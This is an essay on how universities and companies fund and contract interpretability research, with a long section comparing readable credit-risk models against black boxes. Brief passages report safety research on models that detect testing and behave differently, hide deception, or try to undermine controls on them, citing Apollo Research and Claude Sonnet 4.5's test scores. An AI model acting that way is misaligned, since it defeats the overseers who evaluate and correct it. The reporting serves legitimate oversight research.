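Other companies could pay to join the MIT-IBM AI Lab. David Cox, IBM's director of the lab, wanted only a small number of them "in deep, deep engagements", as quoted in Xconomy's *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*. He would not disclose what they paid.

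The lab's successor has published totals for 2017 to 2026 on a page headed *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. More than 210 projects led to over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures, and member companies put 54 innovations to use. The lab also funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers. Nobody knows how much of this research the same people would have done without the lab.

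MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025) presents eleven selected projects, on subjects from wildlife monitoring to pricing, none of them mainly about explaining a model. Of the two that come closest, one examines a language model's internal layers for signs that it has learned something false, and the other teaches people when to rely on an AI assistant. The lab's directors write that a significant part of its work went into improving IBM's own language models and software. A university group that wants to spend five years on explanations would have to keep persuading such a sponsor that this work matters as much as making models cheaper to run.

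*From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (Hinkel, 2026) describes Irene Ko, whose doctorate on trustworthy AI was funded by the lab. Ko worked with IBM researchers from the first day and now works at IBM. Hiring such students is an efficient way to move knowledge into a company, but a student in that position may find it awkward to publish something that embarrasses a future employer.

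On 29 April 2026, MIT and IBM replaced their lab with one that also covers quantum computing. The announcement, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, still lists transparency among the needs of business software. Andreas will co-lead the AI research, and this may help interpretability because Andreas has worked on it. Woods reports that at a 2022 event for MIT's company members, Andreas presented a method that automatically labels what each neuron in an image network detects.

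### A fellowship and a consortium

A company can start small by funding one doctoral student. In October 2026, Mace AI (2026) announced that it would do this at the University of Virginia, in Chirag Agarwal's laboratory, which studies interpretability and AI safety. The funding covers the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew.

Greg Frank, a co-founder of Mace AI, said a university lets researchers develop methods that others can inspect and verify. This is a good reason to fund work outside the company. But Mace AI sells tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the fellowship supports new methods for evaluating them. The student might find that a cheaper method works better than the sponsor's product while the sponsor is deciding whether to renew the funding. A grant covering the whole doctorate would reduce the pressure on the student, as would a promise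 from the university to replace the money if the company withdrew it.

A consortium brings in several companies and the people who would use the explanations. EXPLAIN, a project in the European software research network ITEA, ran from May 2022 to May 2025. The engineering company ABB led it, with partners in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. ITEA's project leaflet, *EXPLAIN*, describes a cycle for industrial settings such as a plant's control room. Specialists who know the industrial process see explanations and correct the model while developers are still training it. They then review the finished model to check that it has learned relevant concepts rather than quirks of the data. Finally, operators receive explanations with the model's output, and their feedback goes into further training.

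For a bank, this would mean bringing in experienced loan officers before the model is finished, when their objections are still easy to act on. The leaflet also forecast €500 million in turnover from the partners' new products by 2026, but a sales projection in a funding document is not evidence that the explanations worked.

The partners can also build a project around one product. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, describes how MIT and the company Motional used familiar concepts to explain what a self-driving car was doing. Such a project gives the university a real system to study, but the results may be hard to check on another company's cars.

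### Shared computers and released tools

If a company has released a model's weights, researchers can study the model without a partner, but they still need machines that can run it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory. That is far more than one processor holds, so researchers must split the model across many processors.

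A survey of 184 papers on the insides of language models found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%. Much stronger open-weight models were available by then. The survey suggests that engineering and equipment were part of the reason. Many researchers may also have preferred small models because they are easier to understand, which the count cannot rule out. The figures predate today's models, but the engineering and equipment problems remain.

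The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that Northeastern University runs for researchers. The US National Science Foundation provided $9 million, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The University of Illinois provides the computing capacity, according to NDIF.

The service keeps large models loaded and lets many people experiment on the same copy. A researcher writes code on a laptop that specifies which points in the model's calculation to access and what to read or change there. A program called NNsight converts this code into a graph of operations without running it and sends the graph to the server. The server carries out the operations at the chosen points while the model runs, then returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.

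In one example, a researcher gives a model the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then gives an answer with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code, and the researcher can run it on a local machine by changing the remote setting. This would suit a bank that cannot send customer records to a shared server.

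Companies have released tools as well as models. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In 2025 Anthropic released code for circuit tracing, which maps how internal features in an open-weight model lead to a particular output. Training such tools from scratch is expensive, so these releases save university groups a lot of money.

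They also encourage researchers to study the models for which tools exist. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which is large but dates from 2024. None of this gives an outsider access to the weights of the strongest commercial models, or to a bank's own credit model.

### The contract, step by step

Partners working with a private model need a contract, which can take longer to negotiate than either side expects. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, describe a university team that wanted to train a bargaining program on millions of real negotiations from an online marketplace. The lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts over several months. An early draft gave the company ownership of all "software or methodologies developed during the research", along with every result and report, so the researchers would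 not have owned their own equations.

Bergemann and Ghili of Yale and Mekel-Bobrov of eBay propose a standard contract based on the one that ended this dispute. The contract divides everything the project produces according to whether it incorporates the company's data.

The contract defines "the science", which belongs to the university, as equations, model designs, descriptions of algorithms and figures that contain no company data. It also includes untrained models and models trained only on public or simulated data. Bergemann and colleagues want researchers present when the lawyers write this definition, because deciding whether something reveals data is a technical judgement.

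The agreement should give the company ownership of the weights of any model trained on its data, even if a professor designed the model. If the team starts from a public model and trains it further on company records, the original weights stay public and the company owns the new version.

The company can grant the university a research licence. The university may then use the trained model to run evaluations, produce results and publish findings, but it may not distribute the model, sell it or put it into service. In return, the company may use the university's share of the work for any purpose without paying.

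The university commits to publishing the designs, training code, test sets and paper under a licence that lets anyone use them. According to Bergemann and colleagues, this also reassures the company, because researchers who have given away their methods have little reason to compete with it.

Training takes place on the company's computers, so the company has 30 days before publication to check that no figure or table contains confidential information. It can ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the paper contains something it could patent. If the delay starts only after the review, the paper could wait four months, which is long enough to miss a conference. The company cannot block publication by calling the science confidential.

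Under MIT's usual terms, research sponsors get licences to agreed deliverables such as software, but not to student theses or journal articles, according to *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research* from CSAIL Alliances, the industry programme of MIT's computer science laboratory. A sponsor cannot know at the start what it will pay to use an invention, because US tax rules prevent MIT from fixing the price of a patent licence in advance.

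The Yale and eBay proposal is clear and short enough to be useful, but it comes from people on both sides of one successful negotiation. They don't count failed partnerships or test whether their contract speeds up other negotiations. They also point out that companies already let their own researchers publish methods while keeping the weights private, as DeepMind did with its Go program in 2016 and OpenAI did with GPT-3. That precedent is weaker now because leading companies also keep the designs of many new models private.

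### When the trained model is the subject

Bergemann and colleagues had a bargaining program in mind, where the method is the main scientific result and the weights are the product. In interpretability research, the weights are often what the paper is about. Suppose the bank in the toy example signs this contract with a university:

| What the project produces | Likely owner | What outsiders can check |
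|---|---|---|
| A method for learning small risk tables | University | The whole method, on their own data |
| The four risks learned from the bank's records | Bank | Only what the bank lets the paper print |
| A sparse autoencoder trained on the activity of a neural network at the bank, running on customer records | Probably the bank | The training method, but not the internal features it found |
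| The same type of model trained on public loan records | University | Everything, but the findings may not hold for the bank |

The research licence allows the university to publish findings but forbids it to distribute the model. These terms are most awkward to apply to a model that people can read. The toy model consists of four numbers, so a paper that explains it in full also distributes it. The bank could object during the 30-day review, and the university could reply that the four numbers are its findings, but the contract does not settle which of them is right.

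A black box is easier to protect, although explanations still reveal something about it. If the bank gives a risk score with each decision, a competitor who sees one customer of each type can reconstruct the entire toy model. A real model would take many more queries, but each precise explanation gives the competitor more information about it.

The people in the data face a greater risk. Bergemann and colleagues warn that someone with the trained weights may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, or even reconstruct it. An explanation can also expose a person's data to someone who has never seen the weights. Suppose ten past borrowers had both late payments and high card use, and four of them defaulted, which gives the model's 40% risk. One of the ten then asks the bank to delete their record, and the bank retrains the model. The risk falls to 33% (three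 of nine) if that person defaulted and rises to 44% (four of nine) if they didn't. Anyone who sees both versions of the explanation and knows whose record was deleted can tell whether that person defaulted.

Some explanations reveal records even more directly. For example, a model that explains a loan refusal by showing the most similar past borrower discloses part of that borrower's file.

Before they start, the partners can agree on the smallest group of borrowers for which the paper may report a figure, and on how coarsely to round it. The university can also train a second model on public records and publish it in full, so that others can check the method. An independent researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement can then test whether the findings also hold for the bank's own model.

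The company and the university should also agree in advance on what happens if the university finds a fault. The proposed contract stops a company from suppressing "the science", but a bank could still try to hide that its trained model wrongly refuses certain borrowers by calling this confidential information about its property. This would be much harder if the contract included one more sentence giving the university the right to publish faults after the bank has had a fixed time to repair them.

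### Access to the strongest models

Universities have the least bargaining power with the companies that build the most capable models. How much outside researchers can learn about a model depends on the kind of access the company gives them. With black-box access, they can send inputs and see outputs, which is enough for methods that test how a decision changes when a feature changes. White-box access includes the weights and internal activity, and researchers need at least some of this to use probes or sparse autoencoders. Companies may also offer intermediate access, such as limited internal measurements and documents about training.

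Most outside testing has been black-box, and so are the best-known offers to academics. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded that OpenAI gave safety researchers up to $1,000 in free credits. It found no comparable support at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI, although Meta and the Chinese companies had released open-weight models, which may help interpretability researchers more than credits would. OpenAI made a much more generous offer a year later. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the selected researchers can use OpenAI's most advanced public models for free until the end of 2027. However, they cannot inspect the models' neurons through a chat service.

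Access to a model's internals matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that a model that can tell testing from real use may behave differently in tests, so an evaluator who sees only its answers may miss deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's test scores support this argument. They were misleadingly perfect and changed only when Anthropic's own researchers altered the model's internal activity.

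Companies have reason to be careful with model weights, since their theft would be a commercial loss and a security risk. One compromise is to have outside researchers work inside the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability start-up Goodfire would do so. None is a university, but their experience shows what terms an academic group might get.

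Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether its models try to undermine the controls placed on them or on their successors. The team would look at training, evaluations and use inside the company, and at whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

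By early December Apollo was complaining about its access in OpenAI's safety pilot. Its head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", and Transluce said its pilot did not offer that either. OpenAI replied that Apollo had mischaracterised the arrangement (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI had described the pilot as covering models, training records and monitoring information, with help from staff and computing resources.

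Both descriptions could be accurate. Training records from even one model are more than most university groups ever see. But if Apollo can study only one stage of training, it probably cannot answer its questions about use inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot but insists that it falls short of Altman's promise.

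Companies grant access voluntarily, so they can narrow or withdraw it, even when the other party is a government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, might not get to examine the two companies' next releases. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A university planning a three-year study should therefore secure a contract that guarantees access to a named, fixed version of the model, or choose an open-weight model, which nobody can take back.

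### Who checks the paper and who pays

A company that gives researchers access usually wants to see the results before the public does. In its pilot with Apollo, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's final report. As a partial safeguard, Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can therefore find out what Apollo was unable to examine, even though they may not learn what OpenAI removed. University researchers could ask for the same right, which would do little harm to an honest company.

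Funding can influence results even when no sponsor edits a paper, because researchers may avoid questions that would upset a sponsor. How often this happens is hard to tell, partly because few papers name their funders. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only about 15% of the papers gave usable information about funding. Of those, 29.3% had company funding and 85.5% had government funding, and some had both. The study was not limited to interpretability research and did not test whether sponsors changed any findings.

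Computing power creates a less visible kind of dependence. Hao and colleagues found that universities produced 4,851 of these papers and companies 1,425, but that companies dominated the work that used the most computing power. A research group that can run its experiments only on a sponsor's machines has a reason to stay on good terms with the sponsor, even if the sponsor pays no salaries.

Goodfire is assessing OpenAI's models, and The Information has reported that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it. Readers of the assessment should know about this possible conflict of interest, though it is not evidence that Goodfire will be lenient. OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and how disputes are settled.

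Universities can also seek money from funders that don't sell models. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition that supports academics and non-profits working on detecting deception in language models. Blue teams compete against red teams and must use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. A bank could use the same design even if it paid for the research itself. Its staff would plant faults in several copies of the credit model, leave other copies sound and not tell the university which were which. The university would submit its answers before the bank revealed where the faults were, so neither side could adjust the result afterwards.

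## Building a model that people can read

Once a bank and a university have agreed terms, they need to decide whether the project needs a black box. If people can read the model itself, they don't have to rely on a separate explanation that may not be faithful to it. The usual objection, which DARPA's managers shared at first, is that readable models predict less accurately.

### Scores, trees and sums

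A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts, adds them up and converts the total into a risk. The toy credit model fits this form exactly, with two points for late payments and one for high card use. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%. A loan officer could calculate the risk without a computer.

The usual way to learn such points from records is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a weight w and turns the sum into a probability:

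$$\text{risk} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The best-fitting weights are long decimals, and rounding them afterwards can make the predictions worse. RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, considers only whole-number weights. It minimises L(w) + C‖w‖₀, where L(w) is the model's error on past records and ‖w‖₀ is the number of features with nonzero weights. The constant C sets how much a feature must reduce this error to be included.

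A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Two questions are enough for the toy bank's decision: if there are no late payments, grant the loan, and if there are, refuse only when card use is also high. The standard fitting method tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that separates defaulters from other borrowers best, and repeats this within each resulting group. If a split divides n borrowers into groups of n₁ and n₂, with default rates p₁ and p₂, one common measure of how mixed the groups remain is the entropy

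$$E = \frac{n_1}{n}H(p_1) + \frac{n_2}{n}H(p_2), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

It is zero when each group contains only defaulters or only borrowers who repaid.

This method never goes back to an earlier split, so a choice that looked best at the time can lead to a worse tree overall. Optimal-tree methods score the whole tree at once, typically by its error plus a fixed penalty for each end point. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested one of these methods, GOSDT, which rules out large groups of trees by proving that none can beat the best one found so far. The proof takes computing time, and they found that models built to be as small as possible took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

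An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. With extra terms for pairs of features, the formula is

$$g(\text{risk}) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The bank can print every curve f_j and draw every pair term f_jk as a coloured grid. The function g sets the scale of the sum. If the scale is simply percentage points, the toy model becomes

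$$\text{risk} = 5 + 10L + 5U + 20LU$$

where L and U are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern additive model from Microsoft Research, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). Training starts with a flat curve for each feature. A very small tree using only the first feature slightly corrects the current errors, then a tree using only the second feature does the same, and so on through all the features for many rounds. The trees for each feature add up to that feature's curve. The program then looks for the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining error most and fits terms only for those pairs.

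Without the term 20LU, an additive model misestimates the risk of the toy bank's borrowers, and the size of the errors depends on the records. If hardly any past borrowers had both problems, the model would fit the other three rows and put the refused applicant's risk at about 20%, low enough for a loan. If all four types of borrower were equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error would be 20L + 15U. The bank would still refuse the applicant, whose estimated risk would be 35%, but every row would be off by five percentage points, and borrowers with neither problem would appear to have no risk.

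The prediction also depends on the model's scale. In logistic regression, each feature multiplies the odds of default instead of adding percentage points. A logistic model with no pair term that fitted the first three rows exactly would predict 27% for the applicant, and the bank would refuse.

Even the exact model can be written in more than one way. The formula 5 + 10L + 5U + 20LU gives the same four risks as 20L + 15U plus a pair term that adds 5 when the two answers agree and subtracts 5 when they differ. Late payments add 10 points in the first version and 20 in the second. The partners therefore have to agree on a convention before anyone quotes "the effect of late payments" from a model with pair terms.

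### A competition to explain loan decisions

The best-known test of readable models in lending began in December 2017, when FICO announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* names the partners as Google, Oxford, Imperial College London, MIT, Berkeley and the University of California, Irvine. A FICO announcement (2018) also lists the Department of Defense.

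FICO supplied anonymised records of homeowners with a line of credit secured on their house. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) describes 10,459 borrowers who received their credit between March 2000 and March 2002, with 23 features for each. Of these, 5,459 had been at least 90 days late with a payment within 24 months, and 5,000 had not. Default is much rarer among ordinary borrowers, so the accuracy figures from this dataset do not apply directly to a bank's whole loan book.

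Contestants had to predict which borrowers would fall behind on payments and explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions. FICO also wanted the model to be monotonic in several features, meaning that the predicted risk could only rise, or only fall, as each feature increased.

According to FICO's announcement of the winners, the judges for the main prize considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but had not seen the model's prediction, and how long that person took to go through them. This is a sensible test for data scientists, but it does not show whether a homeowner whose application was refused would have understood the explanations.

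IBM Research came first in the FICO Challenge. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* reports that two undergraduates, Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter, and their professor Enrico Bertini came second. A team led from Duke University received a separate FICO Recognition Award.

The Duke-led team is the one people remember, because it declined to build a black box. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, by Rudin and a co-author, describes the goal of the contest as creating a complicated black box and explaining how it worked. Its abstract says, "One team did not follow the rules." The team's own paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), had put it more mildly, saying that the guidelines asked for explanations but not necessarily for a model that people could read in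 full.

The team looked at the data before deciding. Chen and colleagues point out that each of the 23 features already had a meaning that people could understand, such as the number of months since a missed payment. A neural network is most useful when it has to learn concepts from raw data such as pixels. These features made that step unnecessary, and in the team's experience most methods perform almost equally well on such data.

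They also distrusted explanations added afterwards. A lender might refuse someone for having "too many accounts open" while the same model approves another person with just as many. Each letter would look reasonable on its own, and only someone who saw both would notice the inconsistency.

### One applicant, step by step

The team's two-layer additive risk model sorts the 23 features into 10 groups of one to four, called subscales. The subscale "trade open time", for example, covers the ages of the oldest and newest accounts and the average age of all accounts. Each subscale produces a probability of default, and a second layer combines these probabilities.

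The calculation starts by cutting each feature into steps. The team chose the thresholds with the entropy measure used for decision trees, working on one feature at a time. One feature, the external risk estimate, is a summary score similar to a FICO score, with higher values for safer borrowers. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, give its points:

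| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +0.782 |
| Below 71 | +0.748 |
| Below 76 | +0.595 |
| Below 81 | +0.768 |
| Value is not missing | −1.094 |

An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all five conditions and receives 1.799 points. An applicant with an estimate of 72 meets only the last three and receives 0.269. Training does not allow negative points for the first four conditions, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. Without that restriction, a quirk in the records might lead the model to predict higher risk for a longer credit history, and the bank would have to justify this in a letter.

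The subscale then adds a constant and applies the logistic function σ. This converts the 1.799 points to a risk of 81.9%, which implies a constant of about −0.29. The percentage can be read on its own as the chance of default predicted from the external risk estimate alone.

The second layer multiplies each subscale's probability r_k by a weight α_k, which cannot be negative either, and applies the logistic function again:

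$$r = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k r_k\Big)$$

In the team's online demonstration, the applicant called "Demo 1" has a final risk of 95.2%. The delinquency subscale contributes the most, with 1.973 points, followed by trade open time, with 1.947. A risk of 95.2% corresponds to a total of about 2.99 points. These two subscales alone add up to 3.92, so the constant b must subtract at least 0.9 points.

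The program gives reasons for a refusal by taking the two subscales that contribute most and the two conditions that add most within each. The first two reasons for Demo 1 are a recent delinquency on the public record and a clean history on 95% or fewer of the accounts. The last two are an average account age of no more than 48 months and an average account age of no more than 69 months. Both are correct, but an applicant would learn nothing more from the second, so a bank would need to merge reasons about the same feature before printing a letter.

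The team also offered short summaries of the model's predictions for similar people. For one borrower, the summary is that the model predicted high risk for all 700 past cases with an external risk estimate of 63 or less and at least 73% of their revolving credit in use. The program finds the smallest set of conditions that fits the borrower and excludes everyone for whom the model predicted the opposite. These sets averaged fewer than three conditions. Chen and colleagues note that the summaries are true of the records but do not describe how the model reached its answer.

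The team fitted each subscale as a separate logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, then fitted the second layer to the results. Fitting both layers together gave almost identical predictions. The model has no pair terms, and the team reported that it did not need them.

The readable part of the model lacks one thing, the formula for the external risk estimate, which someone else calculated. Davis and colleagues found that a single rule, which rejects everyone with an estimate below 72, is right 70.71% of the time. So a large share of the model's accuracy comes from a number whose formula the applicant still cannot inspect.

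### How the two-layer model compared

Accuracy here means the share of correct predictions on borrowers whom the developers left out of the training data. Researchers also use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The two-layer model's AUC was 0.806 in the 2021 paper, the highest of about 30 models and versions. In 2023, Davis and colleagues, who work at MIT, Peking University and FICO itself, ran their own comparison on the same dataset:

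| Model | Readable? | Accuracy in Chen and colleagues | Accuracy in Davis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | Yes | 73.8% | 74.12% |
| Best neural network | No | 73.1% | 74.75% |
| XGBoost, which adds up many small trees | No | 73.2% | – |
| Random forest | No | 69.7% | 73.77% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% | – |
| Single decision tree | Yes | 71.2% | 72.28% |

The 2021 figures are for models that all received the same stepped features. This was the fairer comparison because the steps helped every method. On the original features, XGBoost scored only 70.9%.

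Davis and colleagues conclude that their neural network outperforms the two-layer model and that making a model readable generally reduces its performance. Their numbers support this only weakly, because the gap is 0.63 percentage points and the standard error of each figure is about 0.9. They are right that small gains matter in a market this large. If the advantage is real, it would mean 63 more correct predictions for every 10,000 applicants.

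The random forest's accuracy differs by four points between the two studies, much more than the gap between the two-layer model and the best black box in either study. Careful data preparation and tuning can evidently affect accuracy more than whether people can read the model. A company told that a black box is two points more accurate should ask how much effort went into the readable alternative.

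### The asthma pattern

Accuracy figures can also hide a dangerous mistake, because the test records contain the same misleading pattern as the training records. The standard example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned readable rules from the same records, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

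In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that kept their risk low.

The network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns the network had learned, so they chose logistic regression even though it was less accurate.

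Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on pneumonia records. It predicted about as well as the black boxes they compared it with, and the asthma pattern appeared as a separate term that lowered the risk. A doctor who sees this term can set it to zero or reverse it without changing the rest of the model. This is safer than deleting asthma from the data and retraining, because the model might then assign the false effect to features correlated with asthma, such as its medicines.

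A bank could make the same mistake. If its staff had called customers with a history of missed payments before each due date, those customers might have defaulted less often than others, and a model would learn that missed payments predict a lower risk of default. Someone who knows how the bank works would still have to notice the odd term in the model and ask about it.

### Many models, almost equally good

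Rudin has argued since 2018 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. This view came from working with the utility Con Edison to predict faults in New York's power grid, a project Rudin describes in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026). The data included barely legible repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. A black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data. After their corrections, the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes had been.

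The general argument starts from an observation that the statistician Leo Breiman named after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models often fit the same records almost equally well. If L(f) is the error of a model f and f* is the best model available, the Rashomon set contains every model with

$$L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance ε that the developers choose. When this set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models. The developers can search it for one that people can read, or for one that also treats different groups of applicants fairly.

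Noise makes the set larger. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illness, divorce and luck, which credit records don't predict. Suppose only 100 past borrowers at the toy bank had both late payments and high card use. Chance would typically move their default rate by about five points either way, so the bank could not tell from its records whether 40% or 35% was the better prediction. A complicated model gains little from detail that the data cannot confirm. Rudin and collaborators have proved results of this kind, under what Rudin calls very general conditions, to persuade people whom experiments had not convinced.

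The argument is convincing for lending, predicting reoffending and much of medicine, where outcomes are noisy. It is weaker where the outcome follows almost exactly from the inputs, as when a program recognises a printed letter. Even where the argument applies, a simple model is likely but not guaranteed to exist for a given dataset, so the bank still has to look for one and measure how well it performs.

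A feature can matter a great deal in one good model and not at all in another, so when the bank picks one model from the set, it also picks which reasons refused applicants will receive. Rudin suggests examining the whole set to find which features matter in every good model, in some of them, or in none. A bank that did so could tell whether "high card use" is a solid reason or an accident of the model it chose.

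### What recent benchmarks show

Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test whether readable models are less accurate than black boxes on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as a bank's records). The answer depends heavily on which readable model and which black box the researchers compare.

The simplest models can fail badly. On some of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came close to XGBoost, but on two others it scored 0.476 and 0.358, while XGBoost scored 0.942 and 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.844 and 0.932 on those two. A team that tries only logistic regression may wrongly conclude that it needs a black-box model.

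EBMs do much better. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC over 40 datasets of 0.9188 for EBMs, 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. LightGBM and XGBoost are popular black boxes made of many trees. However, the EBM's lead comes from the 16 datasets that were synthetic. The published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real ones, practically a tie.

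*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (September 2026) found the same on health survey data. An EBM scored 0.8430, the black box CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL, a newer type of model, 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences under 0.005 as unimportant. Scoring 88,413 people took the EBM 0.1 seconds and TabICL more than 19 minutes. As the title indicates, the differences in reported accuracy came from leakage, which occurs when a feature gives away the answer. People can spot this fault more easily in a model they can read.

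Billa and colleagues compared readable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, were generally the best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as default, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help to predict which method would perform best. So a bank cannot choose its readable model from a published ranking and should try several.

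The strongest evidence against readable models comes from a new kind of black box, tabular foundation models such as TabICL. Developers train such a model once on a huge number of tables, often entirely synthetic ones. A user then gives it past records with known outcomes alongside new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuously updated benchmark that now allows a broad comparison. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51. Models receive an Elo rating, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 91% of datasets. A standard random forest has a rating of 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published the full table at the end of October 2026, including these results:

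| Model | Readable? | Elo rating | Average gap to the best model on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | No | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | No | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear models | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

The last column shows the percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.90, a gap of 20% would mean the best method reached about 0.92.

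By these ratings, XGBoost should beat an EBM on about 65% of datasets, usually by a small margin, and Kumo-Tabular should beat an EBM on about 98%. The old claim that readable models are practically as accurate as the best black boxes was close to true when those were boosted trees, but it no longer holds on average. Black-box models are also improving fast. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from September, places TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, a slower version of that model, first in all five of its TabArena rankings.

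A bank might gain less than this. TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split into training and test records is appropriate, whereas a bank trains on past borrowers and predicts future ones, who may face a different economy. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes splits by time and by group. Kumo-Tabular still clearly leads XGBoost on its yes-or-no tasks, but by 296 points, compared with 555 on TabArena. The BeyondArena table does not include an EBM. The cardiovascular study, where TabICL gained 0.001, is probably a better guide to noisy records about people.

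The bank can check this at little expense by running a black-box foundation model and an EBM on its own records, holding back the most recent year for testing, and comparing their performance. If the gap is negligible, the bank has little reason to use the foundation model. If the foundation model does much better, it is using a pattern that the EBM lacks, perhaps a pair of features that nobody had thought to combine, and the partners can look for it and add it to the readable model.

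### Where readable models reach their limits

All of these benchmarks use features that already mean something. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so a curve for each of a million pixels would explain nothing. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Rudin argues that even in computer vision, researchers can build interpretable models as accurate as a deep network. But these models are neural networks with a more readable structure, and people cannot follow every step as they can with a scoring system. There is no readable replacement for language models with comparable ability, although some researchers train networks with very few connections to make them easier to trace.

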